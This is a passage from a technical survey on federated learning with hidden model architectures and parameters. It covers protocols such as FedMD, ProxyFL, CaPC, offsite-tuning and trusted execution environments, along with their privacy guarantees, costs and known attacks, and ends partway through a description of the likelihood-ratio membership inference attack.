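Most of these checks need access that secrecy would take away. A client needs a layer's weights to compare its units, and the model's parameters to compute gradients. A client that saw only the model's predictions on its own data could still check for jumps in the loss, but that would catch only some attacks. The argument for inspection therefore applies to parameters as much as to architecture. A client that knows the design but not the parameters could spot an inserted layer, but not an ordinary layer with malicious values.

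### Clients that design their own models

Defenders of private architectures can reply that a client designing its own model doesn't need to inspect anyone else's, because the server can't insert a layer into a network it neither supplies nor controls. Wang and Li's point about loading parameters supports part of this argument, since the attack they describe fails because the client's own code defines the model.

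A private architecture is a good defense against malicious ones, but the protection comes from choosing the design, not from hiding it. A hospital could publish its architecture and still refuse to run anyone else's. Designing one's own model also doesn't prevent accidental leaks like the one in Gboard's last layer, and outside experts are less likely to find such a flaw in a secret design.

The reply also doesn't cover the agreed proxy model, which each client in proxy sharing trains on its private data. A malicious participant could propose a proxy that leaks this data. But every client can see the proxy's architecture and parameters, so clients can inspect it while keeping their own models private.

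The two sides therefore disagree much less about clients' own models than about models that others ask them to train. If the owner of such a model keeps its design secret, the clients can't check it themselves. Trusted hardware can prove which code is running, but that reassures clients only if someone they trust has examined the code.

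## Training together without showing the architecture

Clients with different architectures can exchange predictions or proxy models instead of their main models' parameters. Other methods collect encrypted votes or share a network that generates parameters. All these methods require the clients to agree on something beforehand, and some reveal more about the architectures than the method's name suggests.

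### FedMD: averaging predictions

FedMD requires a public dataset that every client can use. Before the collaboration starts, each client trains its own model on the public data and then on its private data. The clients then repeat these steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the public data.
2. Each client runs its model on the subset and sends the server its score for every class.
3. The server averages the scores into a consensus, which the clients download.
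4. Each client trains its model to reproduce the consensus on the public data.
5. Each client trains on its private data for a few more passes.

Suppose three hospitals' models score a public X-ray for pneumonia/healthy as 0.9/0.1, 0.6/0.4 and 0.3/0.7. The consensus is the average, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6 for pneumonia and (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4 for healthy. Each hospital then trains its model towards 0.6/0.4, which makes the first model less confident and pushes the third from healthy towards pneumonia.

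*FedMD* averaged logits instead of probabilities in its experiments. Averaging logits for the three hospitals would give about 0.64/0.36. According to the paper, the choice should not matter much.

This works for any mix of designs because the number of scores depends on the number of classes, not on the architecture (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Model-heterogeneous Federated Learning*). Clients must agree on the public data and the classes, but their architectures and parameters stay hidden from the server and from each other. The server sees each client's scores separately, and if there are only two clients, either can work out the other's scores from the average. FedMD has no formal privacy guarantee, and some attacks use the scores to learn about the training data.

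In the experiments, ten clients used convolutional networks with different numbers of layers and channels, and some clients had only three private images per class. Collaboration raised test accuracy by about 20% on average, to within a few percent of the accuracy the same models would have reached if trained on all the clients' pooled data. Much weaker models, such as two-layer fully connected networks, lowered the others' accuracy unless the server gave their scores less weight.

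Each round used 5,000 public images. With ten classes, a client would send 50,000 numbers per round, regardless of the size of its model. Sending the parameters of a ResNet-18 would take 11.69 million numbers.

### ProxyFL: a private model and a public one

Hospitals and banks often don't have a large public dataset to share. ProxyFL, the method in *Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing*, doesn't need one. Each client trains its private model f together with a proxy model h, whose architecture the clients have agreed on and all know.

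The two models learn from the client's data and from each other. Their losses are:

private loss = (1 − α) · CE(f) + α · KL(f ‖ h)

proxy loss = (1 − β) · CE(h) + β · KL(h ‖ f)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when a model gives the correct label a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities are from the other's. The weights α and β, between 0 and 1, set how strongly each model is trained to match the other's probabilities.

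Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia. The private model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to pneumonia and 0.1 to no pneumonia, and the proxy assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Then CE is 0.105 for the private model and 0.511 for the proxy, while KL(f ‖ h) is 0.226 and KL(h ‖ f) is 0.311. With α = β = 0.3, the private loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 0.226 = 0.14, and the proxy loss is 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.311 = 0.45. The proxy therefore has more to correct, and part of the correction comes from matching the private model's predictions.

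The client trains the private model normally but adds noise when it trains the proxy. For each record i in a batch of B records, it computes the gradient gᵢ of the proxy loss and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)

It then updates the proxy's parameters θ, using a step size η:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σC for each parameter. In the cancer experiment, C was 0.7 and σ was 1.4.

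After each round of local training, the clients exchange proxies without a central server. A client can combine several proxies in a weighted average, but in the experiments each client sent its proxy to one peer and replaced it with the one it received from another. The peers were one step away in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, so with eight clients, information from every client can reach all the others in three rounds. The communication time per round stays constant as more clients join, whereas it grows in proportion to their number if a central server collects all the proxies.

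The standard analysis of noisy training doesn't fully support ProxyFL's formal privacy guarantee. It assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, which the client has shrunk to at most C. In ProxyFL a record also affects the private model, which the client trains without noise, and the private model affects the proxy's gradient for every other record. The ε values of 2.08 to 2.36 in the cancer experiment, and the 1.1% limit on membership attacks that follows from them, therefore need a further argument. Setting β to 0 would prevent this indirect effect, but the proxy would then learn nothing from the private model.

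In that experiment, ProxyFL's private models reached 80.8% accuracy on average, compared with 78.6% for federated averaging and 90.5% for a single model trained on all the data. Institutions training alone reached 73.4%, but this comparison favors ProxyFL because those institutions also trained with noise, which they don't need if they share nothing. For most methods, accuracy varied by 7 to 11 percentage points across institutions and runs, so ProxyFL's 2.2-point lead over federated averaging is small.

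The ProxyFL paper tested a mix of private architectures only on handwritten digits, using four architectures with two clients each. Every architecture did better than when trained alone, and the weaker ones improved the most.

In FedType, the proxy system by Wang and colleagues, a server averages the proxies. FedType trains the small proxy to match all the class probabilities of the large private model, but trains the private model to match the proxy only on classes the proxy predicts with confidence, since copying a weaker model in full could make the private one worse.

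### HAFL-GHN: sharing a network that writes parameters

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose outputs are the parameters of another network. In *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Architectures using Graph HyperNetworks* (Litany, Maron and colleagues, 2022), clients with different architectures all train the same hypernetwork, so the server can average their copies in the usual way.

Each client describes its own architecture as a graph. The nodes are layers and other operations, labelled by type, and the arrows show which output goes where. A round then works like this:

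1. The server sends the hypernetwork's current parameters to every client.
2. Each client feeds its graph into the hypernetwork, which produces parameters for each layer of the client's model.
3. The client runs this model on its private data and computes the loss. It uses the gradient to adjust the hypernetwork, not the model's parameters directly.
4. The client returns the adjusted hypernetwork, and the server averages the versions it receives.

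The graph itself never leaves the client. Inside the hypernetwork, each layer v starts with a list of numbers hᵥ that encodes its type. The hypernetwork updates this list several times using the layers that feed into it:

hᵥ ← ReLU(A · hᵥ + B · Σᵤ hᵤ + b)

The sum runs over every layer u whose output goes into v, and A, B and b are learned. After six updates, hᵥ reflects the layers up to six connections upstream. A small network for that type of layer then turns hᵥ into the layer's parameters. Two layers of the same type can therefore get different parameters if they are in different places in the architecture.

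Clients must agree on the hypernetwork and on the layer types it supports. Litany and colleagues defined ten types, each of which includes details such as the size of the layer's inputs and outputs. A company could combine these types in secret, but if its design depends on a new kind of layer, it would have to add that layer to the public list. The protocol hides the rest of the design from the server and the other clients, except for anything they can infer from the updates, which depend on private data and have no formal privacy guarantee.

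The experiments used four model architectures, including a ResNet-18, and divided the training images among 4, 8 or 16 clients. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the distillation method, the clients first train one shared model by federated averaging. Each client then uses its own data to train its private model to imitate the shared one.

| Share of data per client | Training alone | Distillation | HAFL-GHN | Everyone uses ResNet-18 |
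| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 52.5% | 73.2% |
| 12.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% | 50.1% | 71.1% |
| 6.25% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 71.3% |

HAFL-GHN helps most when each client has little data, but clients do much better when they all use the same design. The gap comes from using different designs, not from hiding them, since publishing the four graphs wouldn't change the computation. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, distillation did slightly better than HAFL-GHN when each client had 25% of the data (89.7% against 88.1%).

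On chest X-rays, with each client holding an eighth of the data, HAFL-GHN scored 72.5, compared with 59.0 for training alone and 78.0 for the common design. Guessing would score 50.

A version that ignored the graph of connections between layers did about as well on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the version that used it. The connections helped more when the designs repeated the same type of layer many times, so that layers differed mainly in their position.

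Communicating one-fifth as often reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But each message can be large. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,728 weights. Litany and colleagues generate a layer from 16 internal numbers, so the last step of generating this layer alone needs about 1.2 million hypernetwork weights (16 × 73,728). Those weights serve more of the model if it reuses the layer many times.

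### FedHeNN and FedDF: different designs that the server can see

*Architecture Agnostic Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (Makhija, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents FedHeNN, a method that trains different models to organise their inputs in similar ways. Each model turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer uses to produce the output. One client's list might have 64 numbers and another's 128, so the lists can't be averaged or compared directly.

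FedHeNN compares the similarities between inputs instead. Given three images, each model can produce a 3 × 3 table showing how similar it finds every pair, whatever the length of its lists. In the simplest version, each entry is the dot product of two representations. The server averages the clients' tables into K̄, and client i trains to reduce

loss on its own data + η · d(Kᵢ, K̄)

Here Kᵢ is the client's own table and η sets how strongly the client follows the group. The distance d is based on centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1:

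CKA(Kᵢ, K̄) = HSIC(Kᵢ, K̄) / √(HSIC(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · HSIC(K̄, K̄))

HSIC measures how much two tables vary together after subtracting their row and column averages. If the same images are similar to each other in both models, the score is close to 1, even if the models use completely different numbers to represent them.

The server chooses a set of unlabelled inputs for the comparison and sends it to the clients. In the published algorithm, the clients send their parameters to the server, which runs every client's model to produce the tables, so it has to know every design. The clients could instead build their own tables and send only those. FedHeNN hides the designs from other clients, who see only K̄, but it has no formal guarantee.

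Makhija and colleagues gave each of 100 clients photographs from only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes and randomly assigned it one of five network designs. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 94.7% when all clients used the same design. Each client's model was tested on that client's own data, so these scores mostly measure how well it tells two classes apart. FedRep, an existing method in which all clients use the same design, reached 85.7%. The comparison set had 5,000 images, so K̄ had 25 million entries, which is more than the number of parameters in a ResNet-18, though about half the entries were duplicates.

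FedDF, an earlier method, also lets clients use different architectures, but it doesn't hide them from the server. Clients send whole models to the server, which runs them as an ensemble and trains new models to imitate their combined predictions on unlabelled or artificial data. According to Litany and colleagues, the method's two main limitations are that clients must disclose their architectures and that it needs external data.

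FedMD and FedDF both transfer knowledge through predictions, but FedDF reveals more of each client's model to the server. FedMD clients run their own models and send the predictions, whereas FedDF's server runs the clients' models itself and so needs their architectures and parameters.

A client can also share just one end of its model. In the system by Liu and colleagues, clients share only the last layer, and they must agree on its size and the complete list of classes. The server combines these layers into a global one, which each client uses as a teacher on its own data. On digit images from three collections with different styles, with the classes spread unevenly among clients, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.9%.

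### CaPC: encrypted questions and noisy votes

*CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) combines encryption with differential privacy. A hospital that is unsure about an X-ray asks other hospitals for a label, without showing them the X-ray or seeing their models. The protocol also needs a helper, called the privacy guardian.

1. The asking hospital encrypts the X-ray and sends it to the others. It uses homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
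2. Each answering hospital runs its model on the encrypted X-ray. The two hospitals then use a cryptographic protocol to turn the result into a vote for one class, split into two random-looking shares. The asking hospital keeps one and the answering hospital the other.
3. Each answering hospital sends its share to the guardian, which adds up the shares and adds random noise. The asking hospital adds up its own shares.
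4. The guardian and the asking hospital jointly compute which class has the highest total. Only the asking hospital learns the answer.
5. The asking hospital adds the X-ray and its new label to its training data.

A vote for pneumonia, written (1, 0), might become the shares (5, −3) and (−4, 3). Neither share alone reveals the vote, but the two add up to it. If the three hospitals in the FedMD example answered, there would be two votes for pneumonia and one for healthy. The asking hospital would probably learn "pneumonia", but not the vote count or how confident each model was.

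Three voters would be too few in practice. On CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 50 clients and noise with a standard deviation of 7 votes, which would often change the result of a two-to-one vote. They say it would be better if the method could work with fewer clients, and suggest that each organisation split its data and train several models so that it has several votes.

The clients must agree on the classes, the input format, the encryption and the guardian, but they can change their own architectures at any time. Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that the protocol reveals only the final noisy label, and only to the asking hospital, if everyone follows it and the guardian doesn't collude with anyone. Their software does not fully achieve this because, as they note, the encryption library leaks the type of activation function (the rule each unit applies) and the presence of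 max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each patch.

Differential privacy limits what the asking hospital can learn about the others' training records from the labels. Every query uses up some of the privacy budget. After about 550 queries per client, ε was 2 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 20 on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 2 limits a membership attack to finding about 0.74% of members, plus the small allowance δ. An ε of 20 gives no useful limit. If several clients collude, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number.

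When all the clients used the same design, accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on SVHN. When they used three different designs, it rose by 2.6 points on SVHN. Adding clients also improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. With 150 clients, accuracy rose by 0.6 points at an ε of 3.50, and with 400 it rose by 3.9 points at an ε of 1.91. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each of the 400 clients had less of it and more to gain from querying the others.

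Running a model on encrypted inputs took 100 to 1,000 times as long as running it normally. A hospital might accept that delay for a few hundred difficult X-rays, but probably not for millions.

### What drug companies have hidden

Drug companies are natural users of these methods because they compete directly and have valuable data about the same kinds of molecules. The two best-documented projects use models that predict a molecule's biological effects from its structure.

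In MELLODDY, ten companies trained together on about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains that every company used the same type of network, called SparseChem. The companies jointly trained the first part, the trunk. Each company kept its own last part, the head, with one output for each of its tests.

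The companies hid their compounds, their measurements, the purpose of their tests, and the parameters of their model heads, but not the general design. The platform relied on audited code. The only secret part of the architecture was probably the size of each head, which depends on how many tests a company contributed.

The main defence was secure aggregation. Oldenhof and colleagues report that a membership attack on a single company's update was over 90% accurate, so a competitor could use one to learn which compounds that company was working on. With secure aggregation, the companies see only the combined update, and the server produces it without learning anything about the data or the model. A company might still find out that someone had used a compound, but couldn't tell who, as long as all ten took part in every round. The project rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy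 too much.

All ten companies improved their own models, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper. The companies regarded their data as trade secrets but were willing to use a common network, which suggests that competitors will sometimes collaborate even when they can't hide their designs.

FLuID, published in 2025, works more like a single round of FedMD. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit, developed it with eight drug companies. Each company trains a teacher model on its own data and uses it to label a common set of public molecules. Lhasa checks and combines the labels, then returns the resulting dataset to the companies, which can train new models on it and their own data. Lhasa's *Using privacy preserving federated learning to enable pre competitive cross industry knowledge* (2023) describes Effiris, an earlier Lhasa platform that used the same approach.

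Companies need to share only the labels, so the architecture of each company's teacher model can stay private. Lhasa Limited's *Advancing Drug Discovery Through Federated Learning* emphasizes keeping the data confidential and making the original private labels untraceable. Lhasa calls the method "model-agnostic" but presents this as flexibility, so keeping the architecture secret seems to be a by-product.

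One test concerned hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Fowkes, Sartini and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligning data from public and proprietary sources to develop federated QSAR models* that the model trained on eight companies' combined labels did better than any model trained on a single source.

More recent industry work has not made private architectures standard. Apheris' *Federated Learning*, an account by a company that sells such systems, describes how five companies jointly trained OpenFold3, a publicly available model. The jointly trained version did better than both the public version and any model trained by one company alone. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) still defines the method as training a shared model. The new architectures it covers are meant to combine datasets that companies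 recorded in different ways, not to hide how a model works.

### Comparison of the protocols

The table compares the research protocols and the two drug-discovery projects. "Hidden from" refers to the client's main architecture and holds only if nobody infers it from the messages.

| Protocol | What a client sends | What clients agree on | Architecture hidden from | Formal guarantee | Accuracy | Communication or computing cost |
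| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedMD | Class scores on public data | Public data and classes | Server and other clients | None | About 20% better than training alone | 5,000 images' scores per round |
| ProxyFL | Proxy parameters | Proxy architecture and classes | Other clients; there is no server | Differential privacy for the proxy, with a gap in the argument | 80.8% on cancer images; 90.5% with pooled data | Constant per client as more join |
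| HAFL-GHN | Hypernetwork parameters | Hypernetwork and layer types | Server and other clients | None | 46.2% on CIFAR-100 with 16 clients; 21.5% alone | Messages can be large, but can be less frequent |
| FedHeNN | Model parameters | Comparison inputs | Other clients only | None | 88.9% with mixed designs; 94.7% with one design | A table of 25 million entries, plus parameters |
| CaPC | Encrypted queries and shares of votes | Classes, encryption and guardian | Other clients and guardian, apart from leaks in the software | Confidentiality proof and differential privacy | 2.6 points better with mixed designs | 100 to 1,000 times the usual time to run a model |
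| FLuID | Labels for public molecules | Public molecules and the property to predict | Lhasa and other companies, if they choose | None reported | On hERG, better than any single-source model | One set of labels, which companies can reuse |
| MELLODDY | Encrypted trunk updates | SparseChem network and data preparation | Nobody, except probably the size of the head | Secure aggregation; no differential privacy | All ten companies improved | An update in every training step |

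## Hiding a model owner's design from the parties that train it

The protocols in the previous section let each client hide its own model. Sometimes only one party has a model worth hiding, and the others have the data needed to train it. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an internet company that wants several hospitals to help it train a medical language model. The hospitals won't share patient records, and the company won't hand over its model because it was expensive to build.

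The company could send the hospitals a weakened copy, have them train on numbers they can't read, or send the real model inside protected hardware. The first two methods mostly hide the parameters, while protected hardware can also hide the architecture.

### Offsite-tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced the best-known method of the weakened-copy type. The method fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task.

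1. The owner splits the model into a small trainable part, called the adapter, and the rest. For language models, the adapter is the first two and last two layers.
2. The owner compresses the rest by dropping layers at regular intervals. The result is a stand-in called the emulator. If the owner can afford it, it also trains the emulator to imitate the layers it replaces.
3. The client puts the emulator between the adapter's layers and trains only the adapter on its private data.
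4. The client returns the adapter, and the owner plugs it into the full model.

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success:

- The full model with the returned adapter must do better than the original model, or the training was pointless.
- It must also do better than the emulator with the same adapter, or the client could simply keep what it already has.
- It should do about as well as if the owner had fine-tuned the full model directly on the client's data.

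The table shows accuracy for GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. The emulator replaced the middle 44 layers with 16.

| Question set | Full model before training | Emulator with trained adapter | Full model with returned adapter | Full model fine-tuned directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 23.0% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
| PIQA | 70.9% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| SciQ | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
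| WebQuestions | 1.5% | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.4% |

On SciQ and WebQuestions, the client's version scored within about one percentage point of the owner's, so the client would have little reason to come back for the full model. The gap was also small for image classifiers (90.5% against 91.0% in one test on CIFAR-100). It was much larger for OPT-6.7B, a bigger language model whose emulator had no imitation training. On PIQA, the client's version scored 59.4% and the owner's 77.7%. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune that model directly, so they couldn't check the last condition.

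The emulator reveals much of the design because the layers it keeps are the owner's own. A client that received the OPT-6.7B emulator and adapter would have 22 of the model's 32 layers, with their original parameters. It would see the type, width and internal structure of the owner's layers. Only the total number of layers and the parameters of the missing ones would stay hidden. A company whose main innovation is a new kind of layer would reveal it by sharing the emulator. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out leaks of the model or the data, and leave open whether someone could reconstruct either from the emulator and adapter.

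Some layers matter more than others, but dropping layers at regular intervals doesn't account for this. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimates each layer's importance by trying many combinations of layers, then replaces the less important layers with small networks trained to stand in for them. It also simplifies the weights in some of the remaining layers. The client sees fewer of the original layers, but can still see the design of those that remain.

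### FedQSN: masking and rounding the parameters

FedQSN, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives clients a damaged copy of the whole model. The server sets each column of each weight matrix to zero with probability p and multiplies the other columns by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average weight the same. One mask, or set of zeroed columns, stays fixed throughout training, so clients can't recover those columns even by pooling everything they receive. The server also applies a different mask for each client in each round.

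It then quantizes the weights, which means rounding them to a few possible values. For a weight x in a block whose largest absolute value is m, the rounded value with ω bits is

round((2^(ω−1) − 1) · x / m)

With three bits and m = 0.8, a weight of −0.3 becomes round(3 × −0.3 / 0.8) = −1, which the client reads back as about −0.27. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0. The clients train this copy and return their updates. After the last round, the server restores the permanently masked weights from its original model.

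Xu and colleagues measure protection mainly by how much the owner's model outperforms the clients' copy. They use BLEU, which scores generated text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with reference text. Averaged over four datasets, the owner's model scored 33.9 and the clients' copy 25.2. Ordinary federated averaging, which hides nothing, scored 35.0, so the protection lowered the owner's score by about one point.

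The size of the gap is uncertain. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the paper reports scores of both 24.7 and 46.4 for the clients' copy under what appear to be the same settings, possibly because the number of clients differed. The gap also reflects the copy's quality when the client receives it, and the client might improve it with more training. A client that takes part in many rounds gets different columns each time, so it could gradually fill in most of what the temporary masks hid.

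FedQSN doesn't hide the architecture. Setting some columns of a matrix to zero doesn't change its dimensions, so clients can still see the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect.

### FuSeFL: training on secret shares

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) uses cryptography to hide the parameters completely. It splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to that number, as CaPC does with votes. Two servers each hold one share of the model. In every round, the servers pair up the clients and send one share to each member of a pair. The clients also split their data into shares, and each pair trains the model together without either client seeing the other's data or the parameters. The clients return their shares of the result, which the servers average.

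Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each client can add its own shares. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the clients use random numbers a and b and their product c, which they also hold only as shares. They reveal the differences E = x − a and F = y − b, which look random, and then compute shares of

xy = EF + Fa + Eb + c

If x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 2, then E = 4, F = 3 and c = 6. The formula gives 12 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 35, which equals xy. The method is slow because training a network takes a huge number of these multiplications.

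Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini tested FuSeFL by training small networks on handwritten digits, which reached 96.4% to 99.2% accuracy. With 16,000 clients, training was up to 13.6 times as fast as with AriaNN-FL, the earlier system they built on, although communication took about twice as long. They compared FuSeFL only with other cryptographic systems, so the results don't show how much slower it is than ordinary training. FuSeFL assumes that clients follow the protocol and that at least one of the two servers is trustworthy.

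This method also leaves the architecture visible. To compute on shares, both clients must know the next operation and the size of its inputs. FuSeFL's "model confidentiality" therefore covers the parameters but not the architecture.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the owner send its real model to a machine it doesn't control. The processor encrypts the model's memory, and the machine's operating system and administrators never get the key. The processor can also prove which software it has loaded, a process called attestation. It computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if the software changes, and signs the hash with its own secret key.

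NVIDIA has built this into FLARE, its federated learning toolkit (which has nothing to do with the *FLARE* paper on wireless traffic). NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes how it works:

1. The project's administrator packs the model and training code into a virtual machine, a complete software computer, and encrypts its disk.
2. The client starts the virtual machine on its own server. The processor computes a hash of the startup software.
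3. A small program in the startup software sends the signed hash to a remote key service.
4. If the hash matches the expected value, the service releases the key to the disk. If the client has changed the startup software, the hash doesn't match and the disk stays locked.
5. The software checks that the graphics processor (GPU) is also in its protected mode, and training begins on the client's data.

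The client can't log in to the virtual machine, and only the administrator can download the trained model. This hides the model's architecture and parameters from the client. The owner has to trust whoever builds the virtual machine and whoever runs the key service. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* also warns that a bug in the training software could leak the model despite the hardware protection, and that the client may be able to read copies of the model saved to its disk.

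NVIDIA introduced the feature as a "Technical Preview" in version 2.7.0 of FLARE, and its documentation still used that label in July 2026. The notes for version 2.8.0 list more secure attestation but no full release. The feature runs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's roadmap lists support for Intel's equivalent in version 2.9.1, due at the end of 2026.

### Google's verifiable system

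Google uses TEEs to let clients verify what happens to their data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its new system for the Gboard keyboard, in which phones no longer train the model. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. The policy contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that runs it. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, gives the decryption key only to a TEE running exactly that software.

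Before uploading, the phone checks that Google has published the policy and the key service's software in a public log, so outside experts can read the program and verify that it adds enough noise for differential privacy. Suliman and colleagues had asked why clients shouldn't just trust a server to train on their raw data and then delete the data. Google's system comes close to this, but with proof of what the server runs.

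Having all the data before training starts also makes the data easier to protect. When training one English language model, the new system could space out each phone's contributions so that no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with eight times under the old system. In a live test, a model trained on the new system used a third of the existing model's privacy budget without affecting typing speed. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, slightly fewer than a ResNet-18 has.

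### What must stay public

Attestation can reassure clients only if someone reads the source code and confirms that it produces the expected hash. If that code includes the architecture, publishing it reveals the owner's design.

Google's system may offer a way round this, because its public program can load private material while it runs, such as parameters or a secret method for processing each user's data. Daly and colleagues explain that this doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee, because auditors can see what the public program does with the material. The same approach could probably hide an architecture. A secret network would compute each client's gradient, and the public program would limit the gradient's size and add noise before releasing anything, so the guarantee would hold whatever the network's architecture.

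This would also defend against most malicious architectures, which make a client's update reveal its data, because the attacker would only see the update with noise added. The code that adds the noise, the amount of noise, the software that isolates the secret network and the expected hashes would all have to be public. Isolation is the hard part, because the secret network might still leak data in other ways, such as through how long it takes to run.

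NVIDIA's design gives clients less assurance. It requires someone to review and approve all the training code in advance. A hospital that does this itself sees the architecture, so keeping the architecture hidden requires an outside auditor whom the hospital must trust. The administrator also receives the finished model, which may have memorised patient data unless the training added noise.

### Overhead

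TEEs slow computation much less than cryptographic methods do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without TEE protection on a server with eight GPUs. Protection made training about 10% to 13% slower, because the GPUs had to encrypt what they sent each other. Running a finished model was about 1% to 3% slower with the right settings, but 30% to 40% slower with the wrong ones. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells this kind of protection. They didn't measure the time taken by attestation or by traffic between servers, both of which federated learning involves.

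An owner can also keep only a small part of the model inside the TEE. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) kept about 5% of GPT2-XL's parameters there and disguised the rest. If X is a layer's input and W its weights, the TEE picks a random matrix R and releases only XR and R⁻¹W. The outside machine multiplies them and gets the right answer, since (XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW. Accuracy on WebQuestions was 32.6%, compared with 32.4% without protection. But R⁻¹W has the same dimensions as W, so the outside machine can see the sizes of the layers. The experiments also used an ordinary GPU in place of a real TEE, so they tested accuracy but not security.

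### Physical attacks

Attestation is only as reliable as the processor's secret key, so everyone involved has to trust the hardware makers. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the machine could steal such a key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise the attack, called TEE.fail, in a poster of the same name. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records everything that passes through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

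The attack works because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise a value without being able to read it. For each signature, the processor picks a secret random number that determines which entries it looks up in a table. By recognising the encrypted entries, Chuang and colleagues worked out this number piece by piece. They then used the number and the signature to calculate the signing key, which gave them an Intel attestation key. With that key, they could forge proof that any software was running in a TEE when it had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check with an attestation borrowed from another computer.

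A client that could do this might get a key service to unlock the owner's model on a machine where the client can read everything. NVIDIA's design currently relies on AMD processors, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on such processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites another attack that needs no physical access and extracts the secret behind the attestation key on an older AMD processor.

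Physical attacks are unlikely to be fixed soon. Intel and AMD consider them out of scope because they expect whoever runs the machine to guard it. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic. Research systems often exclude physical attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large models, doesn't cover devices on the memory connection or swapped GPUs.

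That assumption is reasonable in a guarded data centre but fails when the client runs the machine, because the client is the party the owner wants to keep out. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. A model owner and its clients could likewise use a data centre that belongs to neither of them, but the clients' data would then have to leave their premises, though in encrypted form. Google runs the machines in its own system, so clients still have to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware.

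### Watermarks

An owner that can't prevent theft can try to make it detectable by watermarking the model, either by training it to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs or by hiding a pattern in its parameters. If a rival's model has the same watermark, the owner has evidence of copying. But as Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini point out, a watermark only helps after the theft. By then the thief can study the model's design, and if the thief uses the model only in private, the owner may never find out. Both kinds of watermark also depend on the trained parameters, so a rival that copies only the architecture and trains it from scratch won't copy the watermark.

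## Whether membership inference needs the architecture

Suppose a hospital hides its model's architecture and parameters, and an attacker who can only query the model trains shadow models to imitate it. The attacker has to guess which architecture the shadow models should use. A wrong guess usually makes the attack less effective, and how much less depends mostly on how different the guessed architecture is from the real one.

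### The likelihood-ratio attack

Many later papers measure their attacks against the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced. Some records are harder than others, so a model can be very confident about an ordinary photograph it has never seen and unsure about a strange one it trained on. LiRA therefore judges each record by its own standard:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on data like the target's, half of them with the suspect record and half without it.
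2. The attacker asks each shadow model for p, the probability it gives to the record's correct label, and converts it into a score, log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike the probabilities, these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score on the record and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. A ratio above 1 points to membership.

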